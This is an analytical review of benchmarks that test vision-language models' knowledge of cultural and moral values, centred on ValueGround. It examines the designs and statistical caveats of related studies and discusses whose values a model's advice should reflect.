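*Beyond Words* mainly measures what a model predicts about a population, although its prompts frame the prediction as role play. It also requires some knowledge of food and landmarks, but the selection of pictures removes most of that difficulty. Unlike ValueGround, it can show whether a model responds differently to a country's name and to a visual hint. But each country has its own pictures, so a picture of a religious festival could push the model's answers towards tradition regardless of what people in that country think.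 ValueGround avoids this by using the same pair of pictures for every country.

Using pictures this way also leaves out much of what images mean to people. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, examined 35 papers on images and culture and argue that datasets often reduce culture to naming objects. Their example is a circle made with thumb and forefinger, which means "OK" in the United States but is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil. Such differences matter little when a photograph only has to identify a country, but they matter more for ValueGround, because its drawings express opinions partly through body language and are the same for all three countries.

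### The same person in different surroundings

In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) keep the person in each set of images the same and change the background. One set might show the same woman in a church, a mosque, a synagogue, a Shinto shrine, and Hindu and Buddhist temples. Other sets place a person in eight countries, or in low-, middle- and high-income homes. The models list the moral, ethical or political values that "this person" holds. Nine models answered each prompt three times, across about 59,800 images and three kinds of values, for a total of 4.8 million responses.

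Howard and colleagues measure how much the background matters by comparing the values a model lists for the same person against different backgrounds. Suppose the model lists family, faith and honesty with a church in the background, and family, work and honesty with a mosque. The lists share two of the four different values, an overlap of 0.5, so the sensitivity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

But a model can also produce different lists for the same image. Howard and colleagues therefore measured how much repeated answers differed when nothing had changed:

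| Model | Same image repeated | Different backgrounds | Share due to random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.62 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 81% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 91% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Molmo-7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 99% |

Random variation accounts for at least 98% of the apparent sensitivity to culture in both LLaVA, which looks the most sensitive, and Molmo. Qwen2.5-VL has little random variation, partly because Howard and colleagues ran it at an almost deterministic setting. ValueGround's reversal rates have no baseline for random variation.

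The prompt also encourages models to use the background, because it begins "Based on the depicted religious context" (or "national" or "socioeconomic"). When Howard and colleagues removed this phrase in a smaller run, Qwen2.5-VL's sensitivity for ethical values in religious settings fell from 0.60 to 0.23, so much of the effect depends on telling the model that the setting is relevant.

#### How survey questions become moral categories

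Howard and colleagues use Moral Foundations Theory to connect lists of values such as "family, faith, honesty" to the World Values Survey, which has no direct counterpart to them. The theory divides moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. GPT-5.4 assigns each value that a model lists to one foundation or none. The model's loyalty score, for example, is the share of its list assigned to loyalty.

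For the survey questions, three other AI models independently assigned each of 239 questions to one foundation or none, and marked which end of the answer scale supports that foundation. Howard and colleagues kept the 88 questions on which at least two of the three models chose the same foundation. For example, agreeing that having children is a duty towards society counts towards loyalty, and so does distrusting people of another religion. They then averaged the answers to each foundation's questions to score each country, religion or income group.

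Howard and colleagues then checked the scores against a second survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in the 15 countries that both surveys cover. The two surveys ranked the countries in nearly the same order on authority, sanctity and loyalty, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.90. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite.) The correlations were negative for care (−0.48) and for both parts of fairness. The study therefore uses only authority, sanctity and loyalty, and can't show whether models misjudge who cares about suffering or equality.

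The check makes the mapping more credible, but Howard and colleagues average the answers on their original scales, so a question with ten possible answers can move a score much more than a yes-or-no question. ValueGround needs no mapping because each pair of pictures corresponds to one survey question.

#### Does the image matter?

The study compares a model's ranking of the settings with a survey's, but it ranks only five countries in one comparison and six in the other. For nationality and religion, only four of the 54 correlations reported for single models and foundations have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

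Howard and colleagues tested what the image contributes by replacing it with a written description of the setting, such as "a person in a Christian church". Four of the models gave usable answers. The table shows how much higher the rank correlation was with the image than with the description, and the last column is the average of the four models.

| Settings and survey | Gemma 3 | LLaVA-v1.6 | Molmo | Qwen2.5-VL | Average |
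|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, moral questionnaire | −0.14 | −0.16 | +0.13 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Countries, World Values Survey | +0.01 | +0.30 | +0.39 | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Religions, World Values Survey | −0.20 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.37 | +0.06 |
| Income groups, World Values Survey | +0.28 | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.31 |

Howard and colleagues conclude that text matters most for nationality, while religion and economic status depend strongly on the image. The evidence is strongest for economic status, where the image helped all four models. The result for religion comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-VL, and the result for nationality depends on which survey is used.

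The comparison is also uneven because the text version has only 153 responses per model, or nine for each setting, compared with hundreds of thousands for the images. Random variation in so few answers tends to pull a correlation towards zero, which makes the image look more useful than it is. Qwen2.5-VL also ran with much more randomness in the text version, which could explain part of its large difference on religion.

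#### Authority, income and refusals

Howard and colleagues' most consistent finding is that all six of their main models reverse the survey's pattern for authority. The models attribute values such as order and deference more to people in richer homes, while in the survey poorer respondents favour authority more. But some models are more accurately described as showing a clear difference between income groups where the survey has almost none. The survey's average authority scores are −0.65 for the low-income group, −0.68 for the middle group and −0.65 for the high-income group, whereas the six countries range from −1.31 to −0.41. In Qwen2.5-VL's answers, authority makes up 11% of the values for low-income homes and 22% for the other two groups.

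The income groups may not match either. Survey respondents place their household on an income scale for their own country, while the photographs of homes come from 63 countries with very different living standards.

A comparison across races is more convincing, because the survey order is the same for every race. Gemma 3 matched the survey's order for 85% of pairs of income settings when the person was Black, but only 19% when the person was Middle Eastern. Three other models also scored below chance for Middle Eastern people. The models may attribute faith, family and deference to a Middle Eastern person in any home. ValueGround could not detect this, because it doesn't vary the race of the people in a drawing.

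Another model, Gemma 4 31B, refused to answer more than 90% of the prompts. This may be the better response, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can tell an individual's values from a room or a temple. By contrast, a question about the average opinion in Turkey can be answered.

The study therefore measures beliefs about people, but those people are individuals in a setting rather than a national population. Its results also depend on whether a model recognises the setting. In religious settings, Molmo and LLaVA identified the place in 52% to 58% of cases, while the other four models did so in 75% to 86%.

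### Pictures that the model judges

A test can also leave out the country and ask for the model's own reaction. *Value-Spectrum* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models "Do you like the content of this image?" and required a one-word answer, yes or no. The images came from a collection of 50,191 screenshots of short videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Each of Schwartz's ten basic values had keywords, such as "equality", "globe" and "handshake" for universalism, and a program found the images closest to each keyword. The preference score is the percentage of images for which a model answered yes.

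Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it liked 70% of the images for universalism but only 34% of those for stimulation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was between 82% and 94% for every value, while InternVL2's was never above 54%. These differences between models may reflect a general tendency to answer yes rather than the strength of each model's preference for the values. ValueGround avoids this problem because a model has to choose between two pictures.

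With ten keywords per value and five images per keyword, each score is based on about 50 images. A score of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so many of the smaller differences between values could be due to chance. The pictures also don't always clearly represent one value. A handshake might show equality or a business deal, which fits achievement or power better.

*Value-Spectrum* measures what a model favours, or at least what it reports liking, so there is no right answer. It uses 50 images per value, which makes its results less dependent on a single scene than ValueGround's. But the images also differ in other ways, such as quality, mood and subject, and a model might dislike an image for any of these reasons.

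Other tests ask for moral judgments and compare them with people's. In *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use image pairs that look closer to ValueGround's. They started from 1,160 short descriptions of wrongdoing and generated a scene for each, with a speech bubble for the main character. They then made a morally acceptable version by keeping the scene and replacing the words in the bubble. The model judges whether the behaviour in each version is morally wrong.

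The two pictures are nearly identical, but only because the moral difference is in the text of the speech bubbles. Such a pair would not qualify for ValueGround, which excludes pictures with readable words. The bubbles make it possible to test lies, insults and hidden motives, which are hard to draw, but a model can solve the task by reading them and largely ignoring the scene. Even so, InternVL3-38B was right only 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

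*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) reduces the role of text by using 1,264 photographs without captions from Moralise, a 2025 collection of real-world images that people labelled as morally wrong or not. It also uses 600 images from *MM-MoralBench*, chosen because they are understandable on their own. Photographs are closer than drawings to the images a model receives in ordinary use, but the acceptable and unacceptable scenes no longer match each other.

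*MM-SCALE* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes the words, the reverse of ValueGround. It has 8,444 images and 21,977 descriptions of actions, which people rated from 1 to 5 for moral acceptability. The raters also recorded whether their judgment came from the text, the image or both. When two actions for the same image had average ratings at least one point apart, models put them in the right order only 53% to 62% of the time.

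The models nevertheless did well on NDCG, a common ranking score that gives most weight to the top of a list. This is possible because there are only about 2.6 actions per image. If two actions have ratings of 5 and 3 and a model puts them in the wrong order, the simplest version of the formula still gives

(3 + 5/log₂3) / (5 + 3/log₂3) = 0.89.

A score of 0.89 out of 1 is the lowest possible for those two actions, so it looks better than it is. ValueGround's accuracy is similarly misleading when readers compare it with 50% instead of the country-blind baseline.

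Moral dilemmas come closer to measuring the model's own priorities, because it has to choose what to do. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, LLaVA-v1.6-34B gave more weight to care and loyalty when the dilemmas were presented as images, and largely stopped weighing authority and purity. A model's priorities in text may therefore be a poor guide to its priorities with images, even when no country is involved.

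### Pictures as prompts for stories

All the tests described so far restrict the answer to a choice, a rating or a short list. In *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) instead had five models write children's stories from an image. Each prompt asked for a story about one of 35 concepts, such as honesty or empathy, for a child of one of 42 nationalities (for example, "for an Indian kid"). Each model wrote ten stories per prompt, for a total of 73,500.

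The stories varied with nationality. Indian children had names like Priya and ate ladoos, Polish children ate pierogi, and Egyptian stories featured pharaohs and pyramids. Mukherjee and Ghosh then tested whether countries with similar values got similar stories. They measured how similar the stories' wording was and compared this with the distances between countries in the World Values Survey and in Hofstede's framework, which describes national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism.

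Countries with similar values did not get noticeably more similar stories. The correlations were close to zero for the World Values Survey, and for Hofstede's dimensions they ranged from about −0.1 for the two Gemma models to 0.02 for a Qwen model.

This is only weak evidence that the models know nothing about values. Stories about obeying and defying a grandmother can share most of their words, and two stories with the same moral can have different names and food. The prompt also fixes the story's main value. If every country gets a story about honesty, national differences in values have less room to appear.

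The cause of the differences between stories is also unclear. Mukherjee and Ghosh write that they kept the images constant, but they also describe searching for a separate image for each concept and nationality, such as "kindness for a Canadian kid". If the images did differ, the nationality in the prompt, the image or both could have changed the stories.

An automatic measure of cultural fit was misleading too. Mukherjee and Ghosh used CLIP to test whether a story could be matched to the image it came from. The small SmolVLM2 model had the highest average score, 28.7%, against 22.2% for Gemma 3 12B. But when two people and a Claude model rated 50 stories per model for cultural quality, SmolVLM2 came last with 4.05 out of 10 and Gemma 3 12B came first with 6.81. SmolVLM2's stories were also the shortest, which may have made them easier for CLIP to match.

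The study mostly measures knowledge of names, food and customs. Its strength is that it shows what a model writes without a list of answers to choose from, which is closer to how people use these systems. ValueGround can't show this, but it can test whether a particular answer agrees with a survey.

### Comparing the designs

| Test | What the image does | What researchers compare the result with | What it mainly measures |
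|---|---|---|---|
| ValueGround | stands for an answer | one survey label per country and question | beliefs about a population |
| *Beyond Words* | replaces the country's name | the full set of survey answers | beliefs about a population |
| Howard and colleagues | places a person in a setting | the order of groups in two surveys | beliefs about a person from a group |
| Li and colleagues | is the thing judged | nothing outside the model | the model's stated preferences |
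| Yan and colleagues | is the thing judged, with a speech bubble | moral labels | the model's moral judgments |
| *MM-SCALE* | gives the context for an action | people's ratings | the model's moral judgments |
| Mukherjee and Ghosh | prompts a story | distances between countries | knowledge of names and customs |

The tests differ too much for scores on one to confirm scores on another. A model could do well on *Beyond Words* by recognising the Great Wall and recalling Chinese survey results, yet fail ValueGround because it can't identify which drawing shows trust.

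Researchers could combine the two designs by replacing the country's name in ValueGround with a photograph of an ordinary street there, while keeping the same two drawings as answer choices for every country. If a model did well with the word "Turkey" but badly with a photograph of a street in Izmir that it correctly located in Turkey, that would mean it has trouble using its knowledge of a country shown only in a picture.

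## What does a good score say about cultural alignment?

A ValueGround score only records what a model predicts, so it is a large step from picking the right drawing for Turkey on nine questions out of ten to being culturally aligned with Turkey. Two papers treat alignment as a matter of how a model behaves. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes alignment with a culture as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects common beliefs there about what is desirable and proper. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a model's responses across many situations to match the distribution of judgments in a community.

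Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The score reflects a stable disposition of the model, not the format of the test.
2. That disposition is accurate knowledge of a country's values.
3. Such knowledge makes the model behave suitably towards people from that country.
4. Suitable behaviour means fitting the national average.

Wang and colleagues do not make this argument. They call ValueGround a targeted diagnostic, not a complete measure of cultural understanding or social intelligence, and they rule out using it to rank cultures, profile populations or support real-world social decisions. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey statistics as a way to assess cultural alignment, whatever the scores. Readers may still be tempted to make the argument when they see a table of models and countries, so each premise needs checking.

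### Does the score belong to the model or to the format?

Khan and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. Neither change should matter, but they often moved a model's answers by more than countries typically differ from one another (the standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

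They found similar instability in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. Requiring a reason before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the results on three dimensions.

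These experiments concern a model's own preferences, but Khan and colleagues also had the models answer as people from each country. On average, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance may be unavoidable, because a model must choose a whole step on a four-point scale, while a national average can fall between steps. This limitation is less likely to explain the drop from 6.14 to 1.94, since the models were the same both times.

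Khan and colleagues' last example is about forced choices, which ValueGround also uses. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when the model had to favour one of two countries, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Forced choices are less of a problem in ValueGround, because they can be checked against survey answers.

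Newer studies suggest that broad patterns are more stable than exact scores. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions, using 30 versions of the instructions. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the model's answers varied more across wordings and repeated runs than answers differed between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is comparable to the distance between real countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

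The noise ratio can be high because the models hardly differ, even if each is fairly steady, so a high ratio is mainly a reason not to rank them. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map still landed in its self-expressive half, as OpenAI's models had in earlier research.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to defending such tests. The study gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom and equality. The models chose that option 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but only 57% when acting for a user. Despite these shifts, the models' rankings agreed more than expected by chance across roles, themes, two languages and two levels of randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role. The middle of the ranking was much less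 stable, and T-lite came 19th in one role and 4th in another.

However, the order of the options never changed, and the secular or freer option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option regardless of content would therefore look consistently liberal. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that this tendency would shift a model's scores, so part of the stability they found may come from the fixed order.

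On ValueGround, the 13.5-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 probably reflects a real difference on this kind of task. The 0.1-point gap between Mistral and Gemma means nothing. No model's exact score is a fixed property, since Gemini's fell five points after a second set of drawings was added.

### Knowledge or stereotype?

Knowing a country's values includes knowing roughly how many people hold each view, whereas a stereotype assigns one view to everybody. A model that assumes all Turks are deeply suspicious of foreigners still gets the trust question right, even though almost a third of Turkish respondents trust foreigners at least somewhat.

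*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to expect stereotypes from language models. First, online text rarely identifies its author's background. Sighted people often write the texts that mention blind people, for example, so a model speaking as a blind person may repeat what sighted people imagine (misportrayal). Second, training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, so less common views within a group tend to disappear (flattening).

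They tested both ideas with 3,200 participants, 16 American identities and four models, including GPT-4. Some participants wrote about their own group and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then used six measures per model to compare the models' answers with each set of texts. When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

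All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Making its output more random did not solve this, because the text became incoherent before its range of opinions was as wide as people's.

These models date from 2023, and the identities were American groups, not nationalities. But in 2026 Yao and colleagues reported similar problems in simulations of people from four Asian countries. Naming the culture brought the models' answers closer to human ones, though the simulations still showed a narrower range of views than real people and matched some subgroups much better than others. Models can also understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries lay close together,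 near the middle of almost every cultural dimension it measured.

A model can match a country's averages and still misrepresent how its people think. Libovický (2026) points out in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that people's opinions are correlated. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He therefore compared the correlations between answers as well as the answers themselves, using four fairly small models and treating each conversation as one respondent.

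With one set-up, Mistral's average answers were about as close to American ones as those of other Western countries are. The distance was 0.022, compared with 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. But its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its opinions were too strongly correlated, as if one conservative answer nearly determined the others. When Libovický had the same model always choose the most probable next word, the distance between the averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188, so even the good match depended on how he generated the answers.

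ValueGround scores each question separately, so it would not detect this. A high score above the country-blind baseline would be evidence that a model knows which side of the scale a country falls on, but not that it has a realistic picture of the people who live there.

### From knowledge to behaviour

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared what models recognise with what they do, using 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The host should not open it right away, according to local custom. The models either chose between two actions or gave advice freely. Two other language models judged whether the advice fitted the documented custom, and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

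The table shows the percentages of correct choices and of fitting advice. The "false custom" is a claim in the prompt that contradicts the real custom, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately.

| Added to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, choice | Advice | Gemma 3 12B, choice | Advice | Qwen 3.5 27B, choice | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 | 43.7 | 77.8 | 40.4 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
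| Country | 75.6 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 74.5 |
| Relevant value | 81.6 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 60.8 | 93.4 | 75.1 |
| Country and false custom | 36.0 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 44.0 | 42.9 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open-ended use. But when only the country is named, lucky guesses could explain most of the gap. If Gemma guessed between the two options whenever it couldn't identify the custom, its score of 83.7% would mean that it identified 67.4% of the customs without guessing, not far above its advice score of 63.2%. The same calculation gives 74.6% for Qwen, almost exactly its advice score, and 51.2% for Llama, below its advice score.

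The results for prompts that state a value are a bigger problem for ValueGround because it tests values. A model told that avoiding offence matters, for example, still has to work out what to say to a colleague whose plan contains errors. Gemma picked the right option 94.1% of the time, or 88.2% after the same correction for guessing, but only 60.8% of its advice fitted. Qwen had a smaller gap and Llama had none. So for two of the three models, knowing the value was often not enough to produce the behaviour.

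False information also easily overrides what the models know. All three usually chose correctly when given only the country's name, but their accuracy fell well below 50% when the prompt included a false custom. A Turkish user who repeats a myth about Indonesia could therefore get worse advice than one who only names the country.

Other studies compare the values that models report with the choices they make. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues gave ten models a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then had them choose advice for 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the two sets of priorities was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people who validly completed the same exercise, so the link is weak in people too. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested six models with scenarios from 12 cultures and also found that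 stated values matched actions poorly. The size of the mismatch varied with the culture and topic.

In both studies the "actions" were still answers to a test. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, choose between pairs of them, and also write their own. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different one in every pairwise comparison, and then wrote about legal options and safety. Across 17 model set-ups, the typical rank correlation was 0.73 between the values in ratings and those in choices, and 0.50 between the values in choices and those in free answers.

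These studies are all about text, and most are about a model's own values. Wang and colleagues did not test whether models with higher ValueGround scores treat people from the 13 countries better. The evidence from text suggests the relationship would be modest. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) brought models' survey answers closer to national ones, but warns that this may not lead to appropriate behaviour in conversations or documents.

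Accurate information about a country's values can also do harm. A model that has learned that most Turks distrust foreigners could help a Turkish landlord understand the neighbours' worries about a foreign tenant, or it could respond as if the landlord shares them. Which response is appropriate depends on whose values the model should follow.

### Whose values should a model fit?

The World Values Survey includes the statement "When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than ..." In a hypothetical country, 60% of people agree with it and 40% disagree. The owner of a small firm there has to dismiss one of two equally good employees, a man and a woman, and asks a model which one to keep.

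A model that follows the majority would recommend keeping the man. The best argument for this position is that the alternative also favours some cultures. When Arif and colleagues named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. An owner might reasonably question why American advice is the default. Didenko and colleagues note that governments increasingly see a strategic risk in relying on models with foreign standards, and some are funding their own.

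Not everybody lives by the majority view. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), people chose between a cultural expectation and a personal preference. They disagreed most about situations in their own country, where they often recognised the expectation but were more willing to go against it. A model that enforces the majority view could therefore be more conformist than the people it is supposed to resemble.

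Yao and colleagues prefer to represent the spread of views. They recruited more than 150 people each in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and kept their individual answers instead of combining them into one profile. With this approach, the owner would learn from the model that about six in ten people would favour the man, and why the others would not. That is informative, but the owner can keep only one employee. Recommending the man in 60% of such cases would match the distribution perfectly but would not make sense as advice.

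Their data raise another difficulty for any target taken from a survey, because people's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete situations. Someone who agrees that men have more right to a job than women might still keep a woman on over a man because she has worked there longer.

A third position is that some principles apply everywhere. Equal treatment of men and women would be one, so the model would advise the owner to ignore sex whatever the neighbours think. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses this kind of principle as its reference point, not national opinion. The position protects the 40%, and the woman whose job is at stake. It helps less with questions that no widely accepted principle answers, such as whether having children is a duty towards society. Somebody also has to choose the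 principles. When Huang and colleagues compared the advice that models chose, the value priorities of American and Chinese models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while those of individual people correlated anywhere from −0.79 to 0.98. Models therefore already share a set of default values, although nobody agreed on it.

The last position is that users should decide. The model could ask what matters to the owner, who may well disagree with most of the country. But the employees are not part of that conversation, and Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences cannot settle matters that depend on relationships and shared expectations. A model may also know only where a user comes from, and Wedgwood and colleagues leave open whether the sentence "I am from Kenya" should change its answer at all.

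| Position | Advice to the owner | Relevance of a good ValueGround score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | keep the man | high, if the average and the majority fall on the same side |
| Represent the spread | most people here would favour the man, but many would not | limited, because the label leaves out the 40% |
| Apply common principles | ignore sex | only for explaining the advice to people who disagree |
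| Let the user decide | depends on the owner | low, because the owner may not share the average view |

Only the first position comes close to the premise that suitable behaviour means fitting the national average. A model can follow any of the other three and still score well, because it can predict that most people would favour the man without recommending him. The score becomes dangerous when developers treat it as a target for behaviour. Libovický also cites research in which training on survey answers made models' cultures more alike and damaged their factual knowledge.

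### The case for a narrow test

A bad score supports a conclusion with fewer assumptions than a good one. If a model correctly predicts in words that people in Turkey tend to distrust foreigners but picks the trusting drawing, it has a problem whichever of the four positions is right. Even a model that gives the same advice everywhere will explain that advice better if it knows what local people believe. Although Khan and colleagues are the sharpest critics of survey-based tests, they write that their results do not show that such tests are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and let others try to overturn the results.

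Tests of free behaviour are also hard to score, because somebody has to decide which values a text expresses. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scoring methods on the same free answers. One method found values in 53% of the answers, and the other four found them in 96% or 97%. If a model's story about a Turkish family seemed wrong, the cause could be the model's knowledge of Turkey, its reading of the picture, its writing or the scoring method.

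In the revised version of ValueGround, Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini have nearly the same text-only accuracy on the pairs they matched correctly (72.3% and 72.2%). With pictures, Mistral falls to 61.1% and GPT-5.4 mini only to 70.2%. If the text-only figure for GPT-5.4 mini is its own and not carried over from the older model, this is a difference between the two systems that a text-only test would miss and a free conversation would probably obscure. Wang and colleagues accept the limitation that real scenes are messier and more ambiguous than two drawings that differ in a few details.

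Arif and colleagues stopped Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false custom in their advice, but left the rest of the prompt in place. The share of fitting advice rose from 18.0% to 58.0% for Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% for Gemma, almost as high as when the prompt contained no false custom (58.8% and 68.0%). The models contained the right knowledge but had not used it. Without this comparison, someone reading their bad advice about Indonesian birthday presents would probably have concluded that they had no knowledge of Indonesia.
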